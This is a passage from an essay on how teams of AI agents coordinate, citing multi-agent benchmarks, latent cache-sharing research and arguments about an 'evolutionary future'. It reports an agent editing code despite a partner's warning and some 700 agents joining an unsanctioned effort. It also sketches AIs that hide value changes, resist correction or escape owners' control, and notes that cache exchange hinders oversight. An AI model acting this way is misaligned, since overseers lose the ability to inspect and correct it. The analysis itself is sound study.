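| Agents kept a mistaken view of the problem after a correction | 1,993 (62%) |
| Agents agreed too early | 1,913 (60%) |
| Agents ignored a useful correction or warning | 494 (15%) |
| Agents ignored a relevant result or failed to pass it on | 300 (9%) |
| An agent did not clearly share what it knew | 29 (1%) |

In these debates, agents ignored information far more often than they kept it to themselves. But most of the agents were answering the same question from the same material, so they had few private facts to share. HiddenBench has the opposite bias, because it gives every agent a fact the group needs. Real teams probably fall somewhere between the two.

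Pitre and colleagues also looked at 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91% of them. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Agents stuck to a mistaken view in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Part of this difference follows by definition, since a group can hardly reach the right answer without giving up the wrong one. Even so, the successful groups evidently made many mistakes and then corrected them.

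Adding agents didn't make it much easier for groups to correct mistakes. In groups of three, a minority that started with the right answer was overruled in 11% of debates and prevailed in 8%. In groups of seven, it was overruled in 18% and prevailed in 2.5%. Agents also grew more confident as they talked, especially in debates that ended badly.

Better information helped the agents far more than a new team structure. Giving them the relevant evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Assigning roles had no clear effect, and adding a supervisor made the agents change their minds less often but did not reduce their failure rate. All these agents used open models, some very small, so the best current models may be better at using corrections.

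*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, an earlier and broader study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), sorts failures into 14 kinds under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. According to Pitre and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Poor design and weak checking can also spoil the work of a single agent, so the number of failed AI teams doesn't measure how often coordination fails. To find out what the team adds, we need to compare it with one agent doing the whole job.

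### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for programming. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in an existing piece of software. The features are compatible but affect overlapping parts of the code. Either one agent adds both features, or two agents add one each in separate copies of the software while exchanging messages. The researchers then merge the two copies and test whether both features work.

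| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The two strongest models had over 40% fewer successes when they worked in pairs. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Dividing the work doesn't have to do this much damage. Khatua and colleagues report in the conference version of the work that pairs of human developers completed nine tasks out of ten under the same restrictions, while the agents completed three.

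The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't measurably increase success. Agents that opened with a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for those that didn't. But the plans were mostly about which lines each agent would edit, and two agents could agree on that without discussing what the code on those lines should do.

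The researchers closely read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. As in the debates, most of the trouble came after the agents had communicated. In 42% of the failures, one agent had explained its plan, but the other worked as though the first agent's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 26%, an agent failed to say something or to answer a question.

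CooperBench isn't a perfect test of a common goal, because each agent had instructions for only its own feature. Neither gained if the other failed, but each may have put its own feature first. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged the other's warning that an edit would cause a conflict, then made the edit anyway. An agent that cared equally about both features might have stopped. Khatua and colleagues tried improving the agents' instructions, but this helped only slightly.

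CooperBench suggests that how developers train models may be partly to blame for poor coordination. A model that deals with the public learns to doubt claims it can't check, but agents in these tests couldn't see their partner's copy of the software and had to trust what the partner told them. Agents could make this easier by pasting the code they had written into a message, or by agreeing on exact boundaries. A few pairs did this without being told to, and were more likely to succeed.

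*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding most of the conversation between agents. A planner would assign them parts of the code that don't overlap, and would merge any change that other agents' work depends on before merging that work. Fixed assignments helped the teams studied by Mieczkowski and colleagues in a similar way.

When Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to four on 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% to 30.0%. Some of this fall may not be due to poor coordination. If each agent added its own feature, as in the main experiment, four agents had to get four features right instead of two. Two agents that each independently succeed 83% of the time would both succeed about 69% of the time, matching the observed rate for pairs, while four such agents would all succeed 47% of the time. Extra trouble in coordinating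 would then explain only the fall from 47% to 30%.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

CooperBench's designers chose tasks in which agents were likely to get in each other's way. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. In some teams the agents worked separately and combined their answers at the end, in some they talked to each other directly, and in others they reported to a coordinating agent.

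The results varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which would raise a score of 30% to 54%. Agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher on web browsing. But every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent on planning in a game. Financial analysis divides easily into parts that agents can do at the same time, while each step of a plan depends on the one before.

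A team had no more computing power in total than a single agent, so each member could do less reasoning. This makes the comparison fair, but some of the teams' loss in performance comes from dividing a fixed amount of computing power among their members. The loss might be smaller for a company that could give each agent more.

Teams also multiplied errors less when a coordinator checked the work before using it. By the researchers' measure, these teams multiplied errors by 4.4, compared with 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately. This supports the view that AI teams will need oversight even if all their members want the same thing, and that fairly simple oversight can help a lot.

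Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than 45% of the tasks. If this held generally, teams would become less useful as models improved. But their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results, and later work includes clear exceptions. In *DrugCoding* (2026), which tested agents on programming for drug discovery, one agent using GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for a team. The average across seven models rose only from 96.8% to 97.4%, and three of the models did slightly worse in teams.

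Larger teams also need more communication. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how agents plan physical tasks together, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. A single controller with all the agents' information did better than agents deciding separately, and letting the separate agents exchange messages closed only part of the gap. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. Adding more agents raised the average.

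Dai expects shared values to remove a similar limit, in which costs rise faster than the number of workers. Eight is a very small number for an economy run by one AI. But that figure applies to one way of organising one kind of project, and a company could run thousands of small teams that rarely need to talk to each other.

### Very large teams

Some much larger efforts seem to have worked. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, has described how about 50 agent workflows ported Bun's codebase in 11 days. Porting, which means rewriting software to work in a new language or environment, suits a large team unusually well because the agents can check each part against the original program.

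Sumner's account covers a single project and has no baseline to show how much effort went into coordination. Suppose one workflow would have needed 300 days. Fifty perfectly coordinated workflows would have finished in six, so a team of fifty that took 11 would have wasted almost half its effort but still been 27 times as fast as one workflow. A team can therefore get a spectacular result while losing a large share of its effort to coordination, as long as the workers are cheap enough.

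METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned effort through a shared message board. This is strong evidence that agents can join a common project without a person assigning them to it, and on a far larger scale than in any laboratory experiment. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated efficiently, because the number of participants doesn't measure how much each contributed or how often they repeated each other's work.

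### Whether newer models lose less

*Relic* (2026) reports results on 47 of the CooperBench tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than those Khatua and colleagues tested. One agent completed 26 tasks and an ordinary pair completed 13, so working in a pair halved the model's successes, a loss no smaller than for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two agents using the Relic system, which let them work as equals without a fixed leader, completed 28.

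With so few tasks, the difference between 26 and 28 is not meaningful. The difference between 13 and 28 is much more impressive because only the organisation changed, not the model. On 469 tasks from the full benchmark, the best earlier pair of equals completed 59%, the best team with a leader 74%, and a Relic pair 79%. Only the smaller comparison used the same model throughout, so we can't tell how much of the rise from GPT-5's 28% came from better organisation.

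Other tests give little reason to think that intelligence alone will solve the problem. In HiddenBench, neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning skill reliably predicted how well it worked in a group. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on mazes and found that models which did well alone often did much worse together. Newer models also weren't consistently better at Hayler and colleagues' coordination games.

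However, much of this looks like weak skill. No theorem prevents an agent from keeping its promises or remembering what its partner has just told it, and human pairs managed the CooperBench tasks under the same restrictions. Two rounds of structured exchange raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80% without changing the model. According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers think the problem is solvable if developers reward models for working well together instead of only for producing good code.

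Other losses would remain however skilled the agents were, though better models can reduce them by reading faster and choosing their words well. For example, an agent that doesn't know which error code matters must send the whole manual, and using ten planners won't speed up a plan whose steps depend on each other.

The remedies also depended on knowing what kind of problem the team had. Li and colleagues knew to tell agents to exchange facts because they had given each one a crucial fact that the others lacked, and a planner can separate the work of coding agents only if it knows which parts of the code affect each other. A remedy that helped one team could harm another, as when adding a dissenting agent made the discussions of Gemini 2.5 Flash worse. Without a researcher to identify the problem, a team would have to work out for itself whether its members were missing facts, ignoring them,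 or sharing a job that one agent should do alone.

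## What copying, shared memory and fast communication would change

The AI teams in the last section mostly worked like human teams, dividing up a job and sending each other written messages. But a company can also copy an AI exactly, give all the copies a shared memory, pass the contents of one model's working memory directly to another, and examine the files that make up a system. Dai and Patel both expect abilities like these to help AIs coordinate far better than people do. How much these abilities help a team depends on what makes coordination hard for that team.

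### What a copy starts with

If a job takes a year to learn, 1,000 people need 1,000 years between them to learn it. A company that uses AIs can train one and copy it. The copies start with the same vocabulary and habits, so they avoid the trouble that Weber and Camerer's merged firms had with each other's shorthand. They also share blind spots, which makes them poor at catching each other's errors.

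Copies of a language model soon begin to behave differently, because what a model does depends on its context, the text in front of it, as well as its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Suppose one copy reads customers' complaints about a lamp while another reads the factory's schedule. The first recommends more colours, and the second recommends fewer because each change of colour stops the production line for an hour. They want the same thing and would probably agree if each had read both sets of documents, so the obvious remedy is to let them share everything.

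### The cost of reading

Suppose 1,000 agents each write 100,000 tokens a day into a memory that all of them can open. Nobody has to decide who should get a message or wonder whether it arrived, but somebody still has to read the messages. The agents write 100 million tokens a day in total, so if each agent reads everything, the team reads 100 billion tokens a day.

The team could instead form groups of ten, each with a leader who reads what the group wrote and passes up a summary a tenth as long. Each higher-level leader does the same with the summaries from ten groups.

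| | Leaders | Each reads | Together they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of ten agents | 100 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Leaders of ten groups | 10 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Top leader | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

The leaders read 111 million tokens in total, about a 900th of what the team would read if everyone read everything. The top leader reads 1% as much text as the agents wrote, or roughly a page and a half for each agent's day. If the top leader summarized that for the owners at the same rate, they would get 0.1% as much text as the agents wrote.

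Some of what the summaries leave out will matter. One agent might note that a supplier has changed its glue, while an agent in another group notes that a few lamps fell apart in hot weather. Neither fact looks important alone, so both leaders leave theirs out, and nobody connects the two.

Agents read less if they ask questions instead of reading everything. If each agent sends one 50-token question a day to all the others and gets a 100-token answer from each, the team reads about 150 million tokens a day. This is good news for Dai, but it doesn't help with the glue, because nobody knows to ask about it.

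If cheaper computing cut the price of reading a hundredfold, a team in which every agent reads everything could grow only tenfold for the same money, because ten times as many agents would each have ten times as much to read. A team that uses summaries can grow almost in proportion to its budget, but its top leader reads a smaller share of the agents' writing as the team grows. With 10,000 agents, the top leader still reads one million tokens, but that is only a thousandth of what the agents wrote.

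### Passing on internal states

Copies may be able to avoid much of this writing and reading. As a language model reads, it computes lists of numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every word it writes. Normally the sender writes its conclusions one token at a time, and the receiver reads them and builds its own cache. With direct exchange, the sender sends its cache instead.

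A cache can hold much more detail than a message. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 such methods, estimates that one token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while one of the model's internal states has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of internal states, because a message can contain many tokens and the receiver may not need most of the 40,000 bits.

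In an early study, *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Qiu and colleagues had copies of one model work as a planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each passed its cache to the next, and only the last wrote an answer in words. These teams were up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and teams that communicated in text. They also wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast. The gain in accuracy was often much smaller, and on one set of easy science questions a mid-sized model was slightly less accurate this way (98.8%) than with text (99.1%).

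Different models store what they read in different ways, so one model's cache must be converted before another can use it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a separate neural network to do this. It beat text messages by roughly 3% to 5% and was 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test with two very small models, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing an 80-token message. Passing the cache took 445 milliseconds in all, and most of the time saved came from not writing the message.

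These accuracy gains don't prove that one model learned anything from the other, since both had seen the question. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, checked this by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. On a set of school mathematics problems, copies of Qwen3-8B passing caches by Zou and colleagues' method got 93.7% right with either the correct cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping in another question's cache made almost no difference. The receiver seems to have benefited from having a well-formed cache, regardless of its content.

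The result was very different when the receiver needed the sender's information. Cheng and colleagues showed only the sender lists that matched made-up names with made-up code words. The receiver had to say which of four names went with a given code word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the sender passed on | Correct, if the sender had seen the right list | Correct, if it had seen an irrelevant list |
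|---|---|---|
| Its whole cache, to a copy of itself | 100% | 24% |
| 11 of the cache's 36 layers | 32% | 24% |
| A translated cache, to a different model | 23% | 21% |

The last row uses the translator that Fu and colleagues released and shows no detectable transfer of the private facts. The task itself wasn't the obstacle, because the receiver got nearly every question right in all three set-ups when the researchers put the list in its instructions. Whole caches also worked well between copies of four other models, though one of them scored only about 85%.

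Better translators may be possible. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have built if it had read the text itself. When the receiver hadn't seen the question, this method beat both text and the earlier translator in 33 of 36 comparisons. In another test, a receiver that combined the caches of two agents, which had read different documents, did better than when it read all the documents itself. The researchers had trained the translator for that task, which probably gave it an advantage.

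Chen and colleagues also measured how much of a cache the receiving copy needs. When the copy had already seen the mathematics problem, its accuracy was 88% with 10 of the cache's 288 parts and 92% with all of them. When it hadn't seen the problem, accuracy was still low with 150 parts. Messages are therefore harder to shorten when they contain information the receiver lacks, which is also when they are most useful.

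A company with 100 different models might need 9,900 translators, one for each pair of sender and receiver. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to avoid training translators for some models whose caches have the same layout, and reports that the receiver could start its answer up to 12 times sooner than with text. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out that the earlier translator needs both models to be reading the same text, which agents with different jobs rarely are. Their alternative passes on only what the receiver doesn't already have. In early tests, it was 8.5 times as fast as text and more accurate.

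Direct exchange thus reduces the time agents spend putting thoughts into words and the detail they lose by doing so. The sender still has to choose what to pass on, and the receiver still has to use it well. Direct exchange also makes oversight harder. Liu notes that written messages leave a record people can read, while caches are opaque and harder to inspect or secure. Someone tracing a failure couldn't just read what one agent had told another. In August 2026, the systems in actual use still coordinated entirely in ordinary language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026).

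### Keeping copies alike

Copies that differ only in what they have read can catch up by reading what the others have read, or by taking over each other's caches. A company can also discard them and start fresh ones, but then it loses what they had learned.

Copies are harder to bring back together if the company has trained each one further on its own work. Their weights then differ, and what one copy has learned may not be in any document the others could read. Their caches may also become less compatible, although Fu and colleagues mention a system that reuses caches between models trained from the same base, so small differences in weights need not prevent copies from sharing caches.

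The company could instead collect everything the copies have done, train one model on it, and replace them all with copies of the result. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing as reading it. For the 1,000 agents above, training once on a day's output would take as much computing as reading 300 million tokens, or 0.3% of the computing needed for every agent to read it all. Human organisations have no equivalent to this method, and having it available makes Patel's central AI, which absorbs what all its copies learn, look much more practical.

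The saving would be smaller if the model had to see each fact many times to remember it, as models often do. New training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, so the company would have to test it before each replacement. Some lessons also conflict. A copy that serves impatient customers may learn to give short answers while a copy that serves other customers learns to give long ones, and a model that learns to give medium-length answers suits neither group.

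Copies also drift again after each update, so the company has to decide how often to repeat it. Suppose an update costs S, and the daily loss from working with out-of-date copies rises by c for each day since the last one. Updating every T days costs, per day,

S/T + cT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2S/c). If an update costs $200 and c is $4, the company should update every ten days, at a total cost of $40 a day. If an update costs only $2, it should update daily, at a total cost of $4 a day. Making updates a hundred times cheaper therefore makes drift only ten times cheaper.

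### Looking inside another system

An AI that can examine its partner's files may not have to rely on the partner's own account of what it is. Two copies can each compute a short code from their weights, and if the codes match, the weights are almost certainly the same. This check takes very little computation and can rule out an impostor or a copy that somebody has trained to pursue different goals, but it doesn't cover what the partner has read since it was copied.

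If a copy can see its partner's context too, it can predict the partner by running a second copy with the same context. This takes about as much computing as the partner's own thinking, so an agent that predicted nine teammates would do ten agents' worth of work. The prediction can also fail if the partner makes random choices. And if each agent's decision depends on predicting the other, neither can finish predicting unless one agent stops and decides. Sending a message would usually be easier than predicting.

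Inspection could be more useful between AIs of different designs, which have more reason to doubt each other and would need it for the mergers that Dai describes. A short program that assigns jobs is easy to read, but nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's billions of weights what it will do in every situation. Even perfect inspection would not prevent honest mistakes, since an agent with the wrong price in its memory is still trying to do what it should.

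### Hayek's argument and transformative AI

If AIs can record, copy and process so much information, a central planner might do better than Hayek thought possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine this idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. They separate two obstacles to central planning. People can't hand over much of what they know, and no central planner could process it all if they did.

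Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make three kinds of knowledge easier to hand over. The first is knowledge already written down, such as in paper archives that software can now read. The second is skill that is hard to explain, which AI can pick up from recordings of experts at work or from fleets of self-driving cars. The third is patterns that no person could find, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customers were loyal to which products, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its sales data.

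They then ask who should own the equipment, using the example of a chain of cafés. A local manager who owns the ovens has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she can carry on alone if she falls out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns all the ovens. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

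λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This threshold applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, ovens are useless to headquarters without the managers, and local ownership is always better in the model.

With N cafés, of which headquarters can process information about only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

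For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better if λ exceeds 12 when headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 when it can handle 50, and 1.2 when it can handle them all. It may still be better at lower values of λ. So AI favours central ownership both by making local knowledge easier to hand over and by raising K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

In the model, the case for centralisation would be even stronger if the managers were AIs that shared headquarters' goal. Local ownership helps because it motivates managers to make an effort, and these managers would do so anyway. Local decisions could still be better because headquarters can process only a limited amount of information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that AI models could take in up to about a million tokens at once. That is as much as each leader read in the earlier example, but only a hundredth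 of what the agents wrote.

Some businesses centralised with far less computing power. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. That fits their argument, but big chains have other advantages, such as cheaper supplies. Baking biscuits is also unusually predictable, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may struggle for some time with rare situations that leave little data to learn from.

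### More to know and more to plan

In a richer economy run by AIs, faster research would also create more products, each with its own suppliers, faults and customers, and more agents would be acting on more plans at once. Machines would get better at handling unforeseen events but would also create more of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

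If AI lets headquarters handle 500 cafés instead of 50, but the chain grows from 100 to 1,000, then N/K in their formula is still 2 and λ still has to exceed 2.4. Ten times as many cafés also means about 100 times as many possible connections between pairs of cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that if machines can send and process information orders of magnitude faster, and their abilities grow to match, the cases that still need local decisions should make up a shrinking share of the economy. They expect much more centralisation in the end, but the rise may not be steady, because local decisions can be better in times of rapid change.

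That is plausible if the centre's capacity grows faster than the activity it has to follow. But the same chips can run either the centre or the agents it has to follow. If a company always gives a tenth of its computing to headquarters, doubling its computers doubles both what headquarters can read and what everyone else can write. The centre can oversee the work better only if it gets a larger share of the computing or learns to manage with a smaller part of what happens. The second seems quite likely, because a good forecast of biscuit sales doesn't require reading about every customer. It is less likely for new products and research, where unusual details are often what matters.

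### What cheaper computing changes

Cheaper computing makes it less expensive for agents to read, update copies and predict their partners. Agents can also use it to reason more and correct some mistakes, such as misreading the manuals in Chu and Shen's tests. But an agent could not have recovered an entry that the manual's holder had never sent, however much it reasoned.

More computing power also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. If a mechanic smells burning that no sensor detects, the central AI needs a new sensor or a report from the mechanic to find out. Adding a thousand copies of an AI doesn't add a thousand independent opinions either.

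As AIs get faster, the delays they can't shorten matter more. A signal takes at least about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the world. In that time, an AI that writes 100 tokens a second could write about seven, while one that writes 10,000 a second could write about 700. The faster AI gives up more work by waiting for a distant colleague, so it has more reason to act on what it already knows. Physical tests can take much longer. If a lamp has to run for a year to show whether it will last, a company that can rewrite all its plans in a minute still has to plan for that year without knowing the result.

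## How these failures could lead to a future that nobody chose

In the examples so far, poor coordination has wasted money, delayed work and destroyed a spacecraft. It could also affect humanity's future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi asks whether competition could lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an evolutionary future.

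A future that nobody chose isn't necessarily bad. The term excludes a compromise that the parties chose, even if it leaves everyone slightly unhappy, and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

Assadi's historical example is farming. A piece of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming groups grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming too, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. But early farmers ate worse and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

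Something similar could happen to digital minds, meaning software that thinks and can easily copy or modify itself. If such minds competed for work, the most focused ones, or those most afraid of failing, might get the jobs and make the most copies of themselves. After enough copying, the copies' goals could be quite unlike what the original minds wanted. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Even if they later stopped competing and chose their future together, they would choose it according to the values that competition had given them.

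Assadi accepts that these scenarios are highly speculative and that people today often get away with putting themselves at a disadvantage. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could help their economies. But this freedom may not last. Technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate such practices, but it would have plenty of time if technology stopped improving. If growth also stopped and the population kept rising, people might become too poor to give up any advantage.

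### Three things that could prevent it

Assadi considers three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future.

The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but have effects nobody wants. It could come about by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% today to 95%. Power could also become centralised without a war if Dai is right that one AGI could run a whole economy. But no government has ever ruled the world, and one that did would have to last. It might also be a dictatorship, and a very stable one, because its subjects would have no other country to compare it with.

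Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was probably fairly easy because anyone who found another boat in his spot would know who had broken the rules. Countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

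The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let groups safely ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for a long time no farmers could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

### What remains hard when preferences agree

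Assadi's discussion of multilateral coordination is mostly about actors who want different things. They may fail to coordinate because they reason badly, hide what they know, or can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. Both would do better to split the land 60:40 without fighting. But the extra land would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later.

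Advanced AI might help, for instance by running machines that both sides build to enforce a treaty. However, a programming contest in 2015 showed how one side could cheat. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. Assadi also doubts that AIs will coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may find their code no easier to understand than we find our brains.

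Assadi then considers whether preferences might converge. Richer people might have less reason to fight over wealth. Political opponents might turn out to disagree mostly about facts, which better research could settle. People might also discover moral truths, or reach the same values by thinking carefully about the ones they have. Assadi doesn't claim that any of this will happen, but says that shared preferences would make coordination easier. If every member of a group benefits from exactly what benefits the group, the group can't have a collective action problem "in the strict sense".

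Assadi qualifies this in a footnote, writing that even people with shared preferences could have trouble sharing information or overseeing group work, and that in principle this might be serious enough "to create an uncoordinated future". The paper doesn't give an example of how that would happen or estimate how likely it is. In another footnote, Assadi points out that choosing the future also requires a great deal of knowledge about the long-run results of what we do. Without it, people who coordinated perfectly could still bring about a future they didn't want.

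### A lower bound

Assadi argues that if all three conditions are absent, it is hard to see what would prevent an evolutionary future. Anyone who accepts this can calculate the lowest probability they should give to one:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi puts no numbers into the formula. Purely as an illustration, suppose the three probabilities are 60%, 50% and 70%. The lower bound is then

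0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

or 21%. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AIs first. If that has a 10% chance of happening, the bound falls to 19%.

Assadi concludes that to be very confident that humanity will choose its future, you need to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will exist, but not nearly certain of any particular one. If you give each condition an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, the lower bound on the chance that humanity won't choose its future is only 0.8%. But 80% is hard to justify each time, because countries' failure to form a world government may be a sign that they will also fail to keep agreements.

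The formula also shows how much Assadi's footnote could matter. Suppose you chose 50% for the second figure because you think preferences have an even chance of converging, and that strong coordination will follow if and only if they do. If coordination would instead fail a fifth of the time even with shared preferences, the second figure rises to 60% and the lower bound rises from 21% to 25%. This modest increase depends on whether failures of information can lead to an evolutionary future.

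### From missing information to drift

An uncoordinated future isn't necessarily an evolutionary one. When the car dealership loses a sale because marketing didn't talk to the sales staff, the result is waste, and neither department gains at the other's expense. A group with one goal drifts only if something it doesn't want spreads because it is successful.

Imagine that AIs run 100 clinics and all of them want patients to be healthy. One clinic starts prescribing a drug that makes people feel better within a week but damages their kidneys ten years later. Its patients report excellent results, so it attracts more patients and other clinics copy it. Each AI is doing its best for the patients, but the drug still spreads because its benefits are easier to see than its harm.

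1. Everyone in the group shares a goal but can measure only part of it.
2. One member makes a change that improves what the group measures and harms something it doesn't.
3. The change spreads, because that member gets more resources or others copy it.
4. Nobody discovers the harm while the change is spreading. *This is the weakest link.*
5. When somebody does discover it, the group can no longer undo it.

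The fourth step is the weakest because spreading takes time, which gives people many chances to notice the problem. Suppose 1% of the clinics' patients take the drug at first, and the ratio of patients who take it to patients who don't grows 10% each month. Half of the patients will be on the drug after about 48 months. If the clinics have a 5% chance each month of discovering the harm, the chance that they miss it for all 48 months is less than 9%. Since the clinics share a goal, whoever discovers the harm will tell the others, and they will all want to stop.

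But this assumes the monthly checks are independent. If all the AIs are copies that overlook the same warning sign, checking 48 times may be little better than checking once, and the chance of missing the harm could be close to 95%. No check will find the harm early if it doesn't show for ten years. So the chain is most plausible where agents overlook the same problems and the harm is slow to appear. The methods described earlier for checking joint work are also least reliable under these conditions.

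Honest mistakes like this one aren't the only thing that could stay hidden.

| What stays hidden | Could it happen if everyone shares the goal? | What happens when others find out |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | Yes | The agent that made it wants to put it right |
| A deliberate violation of an agreement | Only if the violator thinks that breaking the agreement serves the goal | The others may have to punish the violator or do the same |
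| A change in values | Only until it happens, since the goal is then no longer shared | The changed agent may resist correction |

The failure in the last row seems the most dangerous. An agent whose values have changed has a reason to hide the change, and if the change also helps the agent get resources, it can spread as farming did. Assadi points out that AGIs might be able to store their goals with protection against copying errors, and return to an earlier version if they drift. But this works only if somebody notices the drift and the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

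Dai could reasonably describe this as a failure caused by different values. Hanson could reply that the values were the same at the start and diverged because nobody could check them. Both would be right, but it matters more whether the group can detect such a change in time. If it can, a shared goal should prevent most competitive drift.

### Whether AIs would face a new problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that coordination among AIs would differ much from coordination among people. He said this in a debate about a post by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, on multipolar failure, a disaster caused by interactions among many AIs and institutions. In Critch's story, companies rely more and more on AIs until even shareholders can't get any profits from the companies.

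Christiano thinks the coordination problem among "reasonably-aligned" AIs is very similar to the one among humans, so helping existing people and institutions coordinate would generally be more valuable than studying how AIs learn to work together. Christiano also argues that Critch's disasters basically wouldn't happen if each AI reliably did what its owner wanted, since the owners lose out too.

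Critch agrees with part of Christiano's reply but thinks the problem is different for AIs. He expects companies to use AIs as soon as the AIs are reliable enough to give their owners an advantage. That is a lower standard than being safe for a world economy in which people keep control, so each company's AIs could meet it while the economy as a whole became more dangerous.

Christiano's view concerns AIs aligned with different owners, which have different goals and would carry on their owners' rivalries, so it has little bearing on copies of an AI that share one goal. It suggests that good AI alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent an evolutionary future if people can't coordinate. Neither Christiano nor Critch offers measurements, so this remains a judgement about systems that nobody has built yet.

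Christiano thinks that making people's beliefs more accurate would do more good, relative to its side effects, than making them better at cooperating. Critch largely agrees but adds that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If a company learns that its rivals expect it to break an agreement, it may conclude that they will break it first. Similarly, in the experiment where students chose numbers from 1 to 7, accurate news about the most cautious member made the others more cautious.

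### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

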